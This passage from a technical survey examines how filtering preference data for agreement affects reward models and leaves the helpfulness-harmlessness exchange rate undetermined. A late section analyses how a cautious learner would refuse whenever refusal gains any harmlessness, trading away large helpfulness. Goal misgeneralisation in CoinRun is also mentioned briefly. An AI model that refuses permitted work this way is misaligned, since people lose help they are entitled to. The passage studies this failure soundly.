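| Best and gold models together | 86 | 92 |

The 92% figure is strong evidence that most of the flipped labels were wrong by human standards, but it depends on good reward models. With the two older ones, four in ten flips would have replaced a label that people agreed with.

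The researchers had put all the human-labelled pairs in the first stage, so the pairs in this large stage started without human labels. The flips therefore mostly corrected other models' mistakes and show little about whether a person who disagrees with the majority is mistaken. The test also records only whether people agreed with the label, so it cannot distinguish pairs with an obvious winner from pairs that would have split a larger panel.

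Curation improved the reward models. In an early version of the project, the average benchmark score after eight rounds was 72.2 with the original data, 79.0 with filtered data and 83.0 with flipped pairs added. Filtering without human guidance reached only 74.2. In the final version, the standard 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 26 million kept pairs, averaged 85.8, and the experimental model with flipped pairs averaged 88.6.

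Unlike dropping, flipping a conflict pair's label keeps the pair in the data, so the model is still trained on an example of one objective given up for another. The original labels came from more than 40 sources, which may have had different exchange rates between objectives. After curation, the labels follow whatever exchange rate the gold model learned from one team's annotators. This is an inference from the rule, since Liu and colleagues did not measure conflict between objectives.

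In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the labels in five public DPO datasets with a reward model's scores. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the labelled winner higher in only 70–80% of pairs. The fifth, which contains only code, had fewer mismatches, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easy to spot. The researchers combined pairs from all five datasets, selecting for good prompts, useful tasks and labels that matched the reward model's scores. The mixture was 30% smaller than the best single dataset and gave better results on key benchmarks.

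### Disagreement as error

The case for removing disputed labels is simplest when the labeller was not paying attention. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who are asked to choose between two responses and have no particular reason to choose carefully. They generate one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response with probability $\mu$, then user $j$ prefers it with probability

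$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. The method estimates $\eta_j$ from the user's past choices and keeps only the labels of attentive users.

The formula does not account for differences in taste. If $\mu$ is 0.7, a user who chooses the stronger model half the time gets an attentiveness of zero, whether they click at random or read every response closely and often prefer the weaker model's shorter answers. Cai and Li assume in their analysis that $\mu$ is the same for everyone, and suggest grouping users where it is not.

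A better test of carelessness is whether annotators agree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in which an annotator rated the same exchange more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the annotator had no real opinion. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Only one case seemed to reflect a genuine but unsettled view. Because the sample contains only inconsistent ratings, it does not show how common genuine preferences are overall.

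One study tested the effect of dropping the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings. Dropping them flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the filter shifted the remaining labels toward caution. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing it should not have moved the average so far in one direction.

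This could mean that careful people see more harm. It could also come partly from the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a filter meant only to remove errors changed how cautious the labels were. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether doing so would improve one.

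### Disagreement as a real difference

Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected the individual labels behind two datasets to find out why people disagree. MultiPref has four annotators for each of 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of 12,000 when the excluded pairs are put back. After setting aside cases in which everyone's preference was slight or absent, they found that annotators favoured different responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair:

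| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref (%) | HelpSteer2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38 | 44 |
| Formatting | 20 | 32 |
| Ambiguous request | 20 | 22 |
| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Mistakes in a response | 14 | 24 |

For example, one person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and a reasonable annotator could prefer either. The percentages come from small samples, on which the researchers agreed only moderately, but for MultiPref the differences between style and error are large enough to be convincing. The last row covers errors in the responses that annotators may have missed or weighed differently, so it is not a count of careless labels.

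Most of these disputes are about presentation rather than values such as safety. Safety contributed to 16% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and differences between two kinds of refusal to 20%, but neither appeared in the HelpSteer2 sample. A filter on annotator disagreement would therefore remove many examples where annotators disagree about length, and fewer where they disagree about what a model should refuse.

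Forced choices can also create disagreement between people who find both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge each response separately as acceptable or not. The paper's example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer can be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In the study, three participants judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most judges accepted.

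The 79% figure alone cannot show whether participants shared local views or were generally lenient. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more majority-accepted responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because some give coherent practical or cultural grounds for accepting a response that did not win. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

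Both explanations are right about some labels. The scores for "Hi there!" contain no information about values, while the preference for a short answer about necklaces is real, even if most people want the long one. Filtering only on whether labels match treats the two cases alike. Asking the same person again would distinguish many of these cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that most preference datasets contain few repeated judgements.

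### Training on agreed cases and testing on disputed ones

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2014), in *Difficult Cases*, ran an early experiment on what a model learns when disputed examples are missing. Twenty annotators read ten texts and decided whether each new word was related in meaning to an earlier word. The researchers called a word easy if at least 17 annotators found a relation or at most two did. They called it hard if there was a smaller majority of at least 60%. A simple linear classifier then learned from different parts of the data, in 25 random splits:

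| Training data | Accuracy on easy words (%) | Accuracy on hard words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 78.1 | 64.3 |
| Easy and hard | 76.4 | 65.4 |
| Hard only | 62.0 | 62.6 |

Training on easy words alone gave the best results on easy words. On hard words, it did almost as well as training on the full data and better than training on hard words alone. But the classifier trained on hard words labelled every word "unrelated" in 24 of the 25 splits, so its 62.6% on hard words is roughly the score for always giving the same answer. The easy-trained classifier beat that by less than two points, so it had learned very little about the disputed cases.

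Including the disputed words in training also changed how the classifier weighed evidence from word use in newspaper text against evidence from WordNet, a dictionary-like database. The classifier trained with hard words relied less on WordNet, which had suggested some false links, such as one between "deck" and "buy" because a deck can be a packet of illegal drugs and "buy" can mean to bribe. On easy words, relying less on WordNet raised the share of claimed relations that were correct from 84% to 92.1%, but lowered the share of real relations that the classifier found from 53.3% to 42.2%. Removing disputed examples therefore changed how the classifier weighed two considerations, although these were sources of evidence rather than values.

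*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) reports slight improvements on a medical text task from removing the sentences predicted to be hardest to label, but only when no more than 4–6% of the data was removed.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, applied the same approach to moral judgements. Their ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples, chosen to be clear-cut. They told writers to avoid divisive topics such as mercy killing, had other workers relabel the scenarios, and discarded those with low agreement. For longer stories, they used a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. They kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

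"Aligning AI With Shared Human Values" tested whether models trained on stories with agreed verdicts were less confident about roughly 1,000 stories on which annotators had split. The measure was AUROC, here the chance that a model is less confident about a randomly chosen disputed story than about a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing gives 50%. BERT-large scored 58%, ALBERT-xxlarge 56% and RoBERTa-large 69%. RoBERTa-large classified 90.4% of the ordinary commonsense test cases correctly, so a good score on agreed cases did not guarantee that a model could recognise disputed ones. These models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

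In another experiment from the project, Hendrycks and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to score how pleasant situations were, using ranked pairs from which they had removed those with substantial annotator disagreement. The training loss was the same as for a Bradley-Terry reward model. They then gave the model a trolley problem in which pulling a lever diverts a train from three people towards one. The model scored pulling the lever higher (−4.6) than leaving it alone (−7.9).

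This result doesn't show a considered preference for saving three lives, because the model had learned to judge pleasantness and many of its other scores were absurd. It scored everyone on Earth dying above the narrator having a severe car accident, and winning \$100,000 above winning \$101,000. Its scores were brittle even on harmless subjects, with a half-full cup at 0.2 and a half-empty one at −1.7. Later work such as *DailyDilemmas* (2024) used everyday dilemmas instead of clear-cut scenarios.

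### Whether reward models recognise a split

A reward model could in principle learn that people disagree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, so a small score difference could indicate disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, using reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They trained some on each pair's majority label and others on every individual label.

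Small score differences did not identify disputed pairs. The AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49 for the Bradley-Terry models, slightly worse than guessing, and training on every label did not help. Two larger public reward models had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.40. A model trained to predict HelpSteer2 ratings was somewhat sensitive to disagreement. Its average score difference was 1.22 on disputed pairs, compared with 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed which response was better and 0.86 on pairs they agreed were tied.

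Language models used as judges had a similar problem. One judge picked a winner about as often in disputed MultiPref pairs (73.8%) as in agreed ones (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether a refusal or a compliant answer was better, the judge favoured the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who uses such a judge to settle disputes will therefore push the model towards compliance, perhaps without meaning to.

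### Predicting a distribution of scores

One alternative is to keep every label and train the reward model to predict a range of scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues give each response a mean score $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, where the variance represents how much people differ about the response. The difference between two responses' scores therefore has a distribution too. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference. Training fits the predicted share of each verdict to the annotators' verdicts.

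Suppose two responses have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of people will call it a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts only 20% ties, with about 23% of people strongly preferring each response. An ordinary reward model would give the two responses equal scores in both cases, so it could not distinguish indifference from strong disagreement.

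| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy (%) | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3 | 0.458 | 68.3 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8 | 0.438 | 67.8 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4 | 0.615 | 68.4 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each rating from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9 | 0.648 |

The mean-and-variance model predicted preferences as well as the standard models and was modestly better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed. Its AUROC on that task was only about 0.6, so a filter based on its predictions would still confuse many disputed pairs with agreed ones.

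A more recent method, in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is the chance that a rating drawn for $y_c$ is higher than one drawn for $y_r$:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s_c} p(s_c \mid x, y_c) \sum_{s_r < s_c} p(s_r \mid x, y_r)$$

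Because the probabilities can have two peaks, the model can represent a response that some people love and others hate. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 over four reward-model benchmarks, compared with 71.3 for GPT-4o and 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on the benchmark of real human preferences, 68.3 to 63.9. The models had different starting points, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the methods.

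The paper argues that two-peaked scores can capture annotator disagreement, but its benchmark results measure accuracy, which does not test this claim. There is also reason to doubt it, because each training label rewards moving the winner's ratings up and the loser's down, so a single label on a pair does not directly train the model to produce two peaks. Evidence of disagreement must come from repeated labels on that pair or from similar pairs with opposite labels, and an agreement filter removes much of it.

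Even with an accurate distribution of scores, the developer must decide how to use it, because the language model still has to give one response. Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest removing disputed pairs or handling them specially, so a distributional reward model can also serve as a better filter for disagreement. A developer who keeps the pairs could train the language model on the mean score, which lets a large benefit to some people outweigh a harm to others. Training on the lowest plausible score would instead favour responses that few people strongly dislike.

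## Why agreeing examples leave the exchange rate open

Agreement pairs can teach a model what makes a response more helpful and what makes it less harmful, but no number of them can teach it how much helpfulness to trade for harmlessness. Some simple algebra shows why, and shows that noisy labels are an exception.

### Which weights fit the labels

Suppose a labeller compares responses A and B, and the difference vector $(h, s)$ is A's helpfulness and harmlessness minus B's. The labeller values this difference at

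$$v = w\,h + (1-w)\,s, \qquad 0 < w < 1$$

and prefers A if $v$ is positive. The weight $w$ is the importance of helpfulness. The exchange rate is $w/(1-w)$ units of harmlessness for one unit of helpfulness.

| Difference $(h, s)$ | Value $v$ | Weights for which A is better |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | $1 + w$ | all |
| (1, 3) | $3 - 2w$ | all |
| (3, 1) | $1 + 2w$ | all |
| (3, −1) | $4w - 1$ | above 1/4 |
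| (1, −2) | $3w - 2$ | above 2/3 |
| (2, −2) | $4w - 2$ | above 1/2 |

The top three rows are agreement pairs. Every weight $w$ between 0 and 1 ranks them correctly, so they don't let a learner rule out any of those weights. Adding more agreement pairs would not help, because $v$ is positive for every such $w$ whenever $h$ and $s$ are both positive.

Labels on conflict pairs narrow the range. If the labeller prefers A at (3, −1), $w$ must be above 1/4. If the labeller prefers B at (1, −2), $w$ must be below 2/3. Together, these labels put the exchange rate between 1/3 and 2. Suppose the two leading responses to a user's dilemma differ by (2, −2). The two labels don't settle which response is better, because A is better if $w$ is above 1/2, B is better if it is below, and the labels allow both.

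*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) treats each ranked pair as a half-space constraint, which keeps the weights on one side of a boundary and discards the rest. The paper proves that randomly drawn constraints shrink the set of remaining weights exponentially. Agreement pairs rule out no positive weights because their boundaries lie outside the positive range. For example, the boundary for (2, 1) is at $w = -1$.

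A label on one conflict pair also determines which response is better in some other conflict pairs. If A is better at (3, −1), it must also be better at (6, −2), which is the same tradeoff doubled, and at (5, −1), which offers more helpfulness for the same loss. *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams* (2012) uses this kind of deduction to extend a few stated tradeoffs to many others. Without any stated tradeoffs, a decision-maker can discard only options that another option beats on every objective, which often leaves a very large set.

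A reasonable argument for leaving conflict pairs out is that labeling mistakes on them are harder to detect. If someone mislabels an agreement pair, no weight between 0 and 1 fits the label, so the error is detectable. But if the true weight is 1/2 and someone mistakenly marks B as better on the conflict pair (3, −1), the label implies that $w$ is below 1/4, and the learner discards the true value with no sign of an error. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) shows that earlier methods of this kind are highly vulnerable to false labels.

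### What error rates can reveal

The derivation so far assumes that the labeller never makes mistakes. If choices are noisy and follow the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model, the error rates carry information about $w$. Let the chance of choosing A be $\sigma(kv)$, where a larger scale $k$ means fewer mistakes. Suppose people choose A 88% of the time at (2, 1) and 82% of the time at (1, 2). Inverting the logistic function gives

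$$k(1 + w) = 1.99, \qquad k(2 - w) = 1.52$$

and therefore $k = 1.17$ and $w = 0.70$. People made fewer mistakes when A's larger lead was in helpfulness, so helpfulness must matter more to them. Neither pair contains a tradeoff, yet the formula now predicts that 72% of people will prefer A at (2, −2).

This method needs a lot of data. With 100 judgements of each pair, the standard error of $w$ would be about 0.17, too large to rule out a weight below 1/2. With 1,000 judgements of each, it would be about 0.05. Asking directly about (2, −2) needs far less data, since 100 judgements would usually be enough to tell a 72% choice rate from an even split.

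Cleaning the labels removes the information about the weight. If a developer keeps only unanimous labels, or replaces every label with the majority's choice, both rates become 100%, and every weight fits the data equally well as long as $k$ is large enough.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result. With unlimited data, comparisons with logistic noise reveal how much better one option is than another, while noiseless comparisons reveal only which is better. They stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. In the two-objective example, noiseless labels on enough varied conflict pairs would still narrow the range of $w$ from both sides. The weight stays open when the labels are noiseless and the conflict pairs are missing.

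There is also evidence against applying the logistic formula to agreement pairs. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that people err mainly because tradeoffs are hard. One of their examples is a phone plan that costs \$10.95 a month and \$4.45 per gigabyte. It is easy to see that a plan at \$11 and \$3.45 is better, but much harder to judge one at \$32 and \$1.60. In their model, the ease of a comparison depends on the ratio

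$$\frac{|w h + (1-w) s|}{w|h| + (1-w)|s|}$$

For an agreement pair, this ratio is 1 whatever the weight $w$ is, so people make mistakes at a constant rate, which the researchers call a tremble. The choice rates at (2, 1) and (1, 2) would then be equal and contain no information about $w$.

In their experiments, people were 15 percentage points more likely to choose inconsistently on repeated problems with the hardest tradeoffs than on those with the easiest. This is good evidence that tradeoffs cause errors, but weaker evidence that the error rate is exactly constant without them, and Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that some cases of dominance may be easier to see than others. Still, a developer who hopes to recover an exchange rate from mistakes on agreement pairs relies on a formula that may fail for those pairs.

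### Asking how much better a response is

A more direct solution is to record the strength of each preference. Suppose a labeller would pay \$1.70 to get A instead of B at (2, 1), and \$1.30 at (1, 2). Then

$$\frac{1+w}{2-w} = \frac{1.70}{1.30}$$

which again gives $w = 0.70$, with no noise and no conflict pairs. In principle, a developer could therefore apply a strict agreement filter and still preserve the exchange rate by keeping strength ratings.

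Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected ratings of this kind. They point out that nearly everyone will prefer a response without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so choice rates make the two improvements look equally important. Most datasets contain only one label per pair, so they don't even have choice rates. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers what they would pay for the better response in more than 25,000 comparisons, which took roughly 6–10% longer than asking only which was better. They then trained models with a version of DPO that fits the size of each rating.

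One experiment tested tradeoffs between prompts by having labellers judge two models that differed on only three prompts, then say which model they preferred overall. Training on the ratings favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, training on the ratings favoured the preferred model 91.7% of the time, and DPO 33.3%.

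Whitfill and Slocum also trained a chatbot on the ratings. It produced the preferred response about as often as one trained with ordinary DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). The gap grew when they weighted each case by what labellers would pay (56.7% against 52.8%). The ratings-trained model did worse on matters of style (55.6% against 66.7%). The ratings seem to have shifted the model's improvements from style to substance, which is a change in an exchange rate. But the payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum did not use them to estimate a rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. They also warn that an ordinary five-point scale is not enough, because its steps may not be equally large.

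Their main theorem is that no algorithm using only win-or-loss labels can always find the model a developer would most prefer, even with unlimited data. The proof uses two models, each better than the other on one prompt. Two developers can agree about the better response to each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they would supply identical labels but want different models. Adding conflict pairs would not solve this problem, because the theorem lets the importance of each prompt vary freely, whereas the two-objective example applies a single weight to every prompt.

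Decision times might also reveal the strength of a preference, since people usually choose faster when they care more. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a psychological model in which strength is proportional to the average choice (coded as +1 or −1) divided by the average decision time. If everyone chose A at both pairs, but took 1.3 seconds at (2, 1) and 1.7 seconds at (1, 2), the model would again imply a weight of 0.70. In simulations based on three real datasets, adding decision times significantly reduced mistakes in finding the best option.

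This method would be difficult to use with long chatbot responses. The model assumes that people need a constant amount of time to take in the options, and reading two essays can take minutes. Shubatt and Yang also found that their measure of difficulty predicted response times. If that measure alone determined decision times, those times would be the same for every agreement pair, and we could learn nothing about the weight from them.

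### Dominant options in choice surveys

Researchers who survey travellers have known about this problem for decades. They ask people to choose between options such as a fast toll road and a slow free one, and use the answers to estimate how much an hour of travel time is worth. A route that is both faster and cheaper is called dominant, and a task that includes one is equivalent to an agreement pair. *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) reports that analysts usually remove such tasks because they regard them as uninformative. Some analysts include one on purpose to check that respondents are paying attention, then drop it from the analysis. An agreement filter keeps only the kind of task that these analysts remove.

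Bliemer and colleagues simulated 2,500 people who valued their time at \$10 an hour and always chose a dominant option when there was one. They then fitted a standard logistic choice model to the answers from several survey designs:

| Tasks with a dominant option | Time coefficient (per minute) | Cost coefficient (per dollar) | Estimated value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | −0.200 | −1.200 | \$10.00 |
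| 0% | −0.196 | −1.187 | \$9.90 |
| 25% | −0.247 | −1.461 | \$10.15 |
| 68% | −0.374 | −2.140 | \$10.49 |
| 100% | no estimate | no estimate | no estimate |

When every task had a dominant option, the software could not estimate the value of time, even from 20,000 choices. When only some tasks had one, the estimated exchange rate was nearly right, but both coefficients were too large. Their common scale corresponds to $k$ in the formula above. People are more consistent when no tradeoff is involved, which violates the model's assumption that they are equally consistent in every task.

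A similar distortion could affect reward models, although the survey experiment did not test them. In the earlier example, doubling $k$ from its true value would raise the predicted preference for A at (2, −2) from 72% to 87%. A reward model trained mostly on agreement pairs could therefore be overconfident about dilemmas, even if its weight were correct.

Another simulated design also failed, although three of its eight tasks involved a real tradeoff. This is probably because all three offered the same price, \$1 for every five minutes saved. The model's coefficients could grow without limit, increasing its confidence on the other five tasks, while still fitting the choices on those three. Likewise, a few conflict pairs may not be enough if they all test the same exchange rate.

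Real respondents were less consistent than the simulated ones. The researchers gave the design with only dominant options to 180 people, and this time they could estimate the value of an hour, which came to \$8.68. The published choice shares imply that this estimate depends on about 22 mistakes in 1,440 choices. If every respondent had always chosen the dominant route, the researchers would again have been unable to estimate the value.

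The mistakes do contain information, but its quality is doubtful. Bliemer and colleagues suggest that some respondents were tired, annoyed by silly questions, or not taking the survey seriously. When they switched to a model that adjusts for dominance, the estimate from this design rose from \$8.68 to \$9.59. For a design made up entirely of tradeoffs, the estimate was \$7.33 under both models. An exchange rate inferred from mistakes can therefore depend more on how the analyst models mistakes than one estimated from real tradeoffs.

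They advise avoiding dominant options when designing a survey. If a dataset already contains such options, they recommend keeping them and correcting the scale, since real mistakes carry some information.

Dominant options are less common in surveys with more attributes. Bliemer and colleagues calculate that when each attribute has three levels, the share of all possible two-option tasks that contain a dominant option falls from 78% with two attributes to 56% with three and 38% with four, counting ties as dominance. By the same logic, a developer who adds objectives to an agreement filter will keep less of the data, unless the objectives are strongly correlated.

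### Goals compatible with training

The same ambiguity arises for any learner whose training situations don't separate two goals. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as every reward function under which the trained agent's actions were the best available in all the situations it met during training. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so collecting the coin and reaching the end are both compatible goals. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

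In the two-objective example, every weight from 0 to 1 is compatible with the agreement-only training data. Labels on (3, −1) and (1, −2) narrow this range to between 1/4 and 2/3.

Krakovna and Kramar assume, as a simplification, that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with every goal equally likely. But "equally likely" depends on how one describes the goals. If every weight between 1/4 and 2/3 is equally likely, the chance that the model prefers A at (2, −2) is 40%. If every exchange rate between 1/3 and 2 is equally likely, the chance is 60%. Both ranges describe the same goals. Predicting the model's choice therefore requires knowing which goals gradient descent tends to find.

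Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable if several fit the data equally well even with unlimited data. They consider the data sufficient for a particular use if every reward function that fits it gives the same result in that use. By this criterion, agreement pairs are sufficient for choosing among responses when one is best on every objective, because every positive weight picks that response, but they are insufficient for dilemmas, where the choice depends on the weights. A reward model with almost any exchange rate can therefore have excellent accuracy on held-out agreement pairs.

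*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines identifiability in terms of an infinite, exhaustive dataset. Even an infinite dataset filtered for agreement would not be exhaustive, because the filter removes the conflict cases.

### Acting cautiously where the weights disagree

Decision analysts also meet clients whose stated preferences fit a range of weights. In an example from *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019), the weight on one criterion could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.6. The analyst can choose one representative set of weights or take every compatible set into account. Ordinary preference training produces a single model, so in effect it chooses one set of weights.

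Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose a method that keeps them all. They start from a designer who writes a reward function with particular training situations in mind. The learner treats this function as evidence about what the designer wants, and not as the definition of it. If $\tilde w$ is the set of weights that the designer wrote and $w^*$ the set that the designer really wants, they assume

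$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average features of the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in training, such as time spent on grass, and $\beta$ is how competent the learner assumes the designer is. The learner uses Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible $w^*$. A feature that never occurs in training doesn't affect this calculation, so the learner stays as uncertain about that feature's weight as it was before.

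In a grid world called Lavaland, the designer wanted a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, but the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally would often drive through the lava. The researchers' robot instead sampled several sets of reward weights compatible with training and chose the path with the highest worst-case score across them. Some of those sets penalized lava heavily, so the robot usually went around it. It avoided lava even without a lava detector, though less reliably when a classifier had to sort the terrain into known types.

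In another version, which is closer to the situation with agreement pairs, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training but sometimes disagreed in the test. A robot that trusted the written reward relied on one sensor and went to false targets. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. A language model could similarly look for a response that is both the most helpful and the most harmless, but in a dilemma no such response exists.

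A cautious learner's choice then depends on which option is the default. For example, with weights from 1/4 to 2/3 and the dilemma at (2, −2), a learner that gives B a score of zero under every weight picks B, because A's worst score is −1. If it gives A a score of zero instead, B's worst score is about −0.67, so it picks A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain in an appendix that an agent whose default action scores zero will take that action unless another is better under every compatible weight.

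For a language model, the obvious default is to refuse. Training on agreement pairs alone leaves every conflict pair undecided, so the cautious learner would refuse whenever refusing had any advantage in harmlessness. It would give up 100 units of helpfulness to avoid losing a tenth of a unit of harmlessness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback in Lavaland, where the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it would avoid lava. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential. In preference training, this would mean asking for a label on a conflict pair.

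### Thresholds and absolute priorities

The calculations so far assume that people add up weighted scores. Agreement pairs cannot test this assumption, because any rule that rewards improvement on each objective also ranks these pairs correctly.

One such rule gives harmlessness absolute priority and uses helpfulness only to break ties. It picks B at (3, −1), so a single label in favour of A would refute it. If the label favours B, the rule is hard to distinguish from a weighted sum with a very small $w$. Suppose no response in a dataset gains more than 10 units of helpfulness, and every loss of harmlessness is at least 1 unit. Any weight below 1/11 then picks the same responses as absolute priority. The two rules would differ only for a larger gain or a smaller loss, such as a very useful answer with a tiny risk.

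A threshold rule, like Liang and colleagues' baseline, considers helpfulness only when both responses are safe enough. No single weight can reproduce it. Suppose a response counts as safe if its harmlessness is above zero:

| Response A $(h, s)$ | Response B $(h, s)$ | Difference | Threshold rule picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | (2, 5) | (3, −1) | A |
| (5, −0.5) | (2, 0.5) | (3, −1) | B |

A weighted sum must give the same result in both rows because the differences are identical, but the threshold rule gives a different result in the lower row because A is unsafe there.

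Other rules may pick neither response. *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice* (Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes people who accept an option only if its largest gain exceeds $M$ times its largest loss. With $M = 1.5$, this rule picks A at (3, −1) and B at (1, −2), as does any weight between 1/4 and 2/3. At (2, −2) it accepts neither response, because the gain of 2 is less than 1.5 times the loss of 2.

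In 5,000 simulated pairs with three attributes, this rule disagreed with a weighted sum on 86.5%. That is surprisingly high, because both rules choose an option that wins on every attribute, and about a quarter of pairs would contain one if the attributes varied independently. The study used no human choices, so it does not show which rule people follow. Dubey and colleagues could recover $M$ almost exactly from simulated choices, but noise-free choices on agreement pairs would not have helped, since the rule ranks the options in each pair the same way for every $M$.

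If the labels are noisy, agreement pairs allow a limited test of the weighted sum. The choice rates of 88% and 82% gave $k = 1.17$ and $w = 0.70$, which predict that people will choose A 94% of the time at (3, 1). A very different rate would be evidence against the weighted sum or the logistic formula, but wouldn't show which was wrong. To detect a threshold, a developer would need labels on conflict pairs with the same difference at several levels of harmlessness.

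## When behaviour on the removed cases can be inferred from the rest

Statistical results on missing data help show when a learner can infer the removed preference pairs from the ones that remain. This depends partly on whether the filter uses the labels.

### Filters that depend on the label

Suppose a developer keeps every pair in which both scores favour the same response, whichever response the labeller chose. This filter depends only on the prompt and the two responses. In the earlier example with noisy labels, people chose A 88% of the time at (2, 1) and 82% at (1, 2). Filtering doesn't change those rates, so estimates for such pairs remain sound, but the developer has no data on conflict pairs.

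The reward consistency test is stricter because it also requires the labeller's choice to have the higher score on every objective. It therefore drops the 12% of comparisons at (2, 1) and the 18% at (1, 2) in which the labeller chose B, leaving only comparisons in which the labeller chose A. This distorts the data even where some remain, and removes the mistakes that carried information about the weight $w$.

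Filtering for unanimous annotators has a milder effect. If each of three people independently chooses A with probability $p$, the share of unanimous pairs labelled A is

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3}$$

This comes to 99.7% at (2, 1) and 99.0% at (1, 2). The formula exactly triples the log-odds, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs would still find the right weight, 0.70, but with three times the true scale. It would predict that 95% of people prefer A at (2, −2), when the true figure is 72%. If something the scores don't measure sways all three annotators, their choices are not independent, and the estimated weight can be wrong too.

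Selecting responses by quality does not necessarily reverse any preferences. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses datasets in which the winner is the best of several sampled responses and the loser is an independent sample. With unlimited data, the learned reward ranks responses in the same order as the original reward. But this result covers only responses with a non-zero probability of appearing.

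### Heckman's correction

Heckman (1979), in *Sample selection bias as a specification error*, showed how to correct for selection that depends on unmeasured influences on the outcome. A standard example is wages, which researchers observe only for people who have jobs. Method Atlas' *Heckman Selection Model* gives the formulas. One equation describes whether a case enters the data, and the other describes the outcome:

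$$P(D_i = 1 \mid Z_i) = \Phi(Z_i'\gamma), \qquad Y_i = X_i'\beta + \varepsilon_i$$

Researchers see $Y_i$ only when $D_i = 1$. Among those cases, its average is

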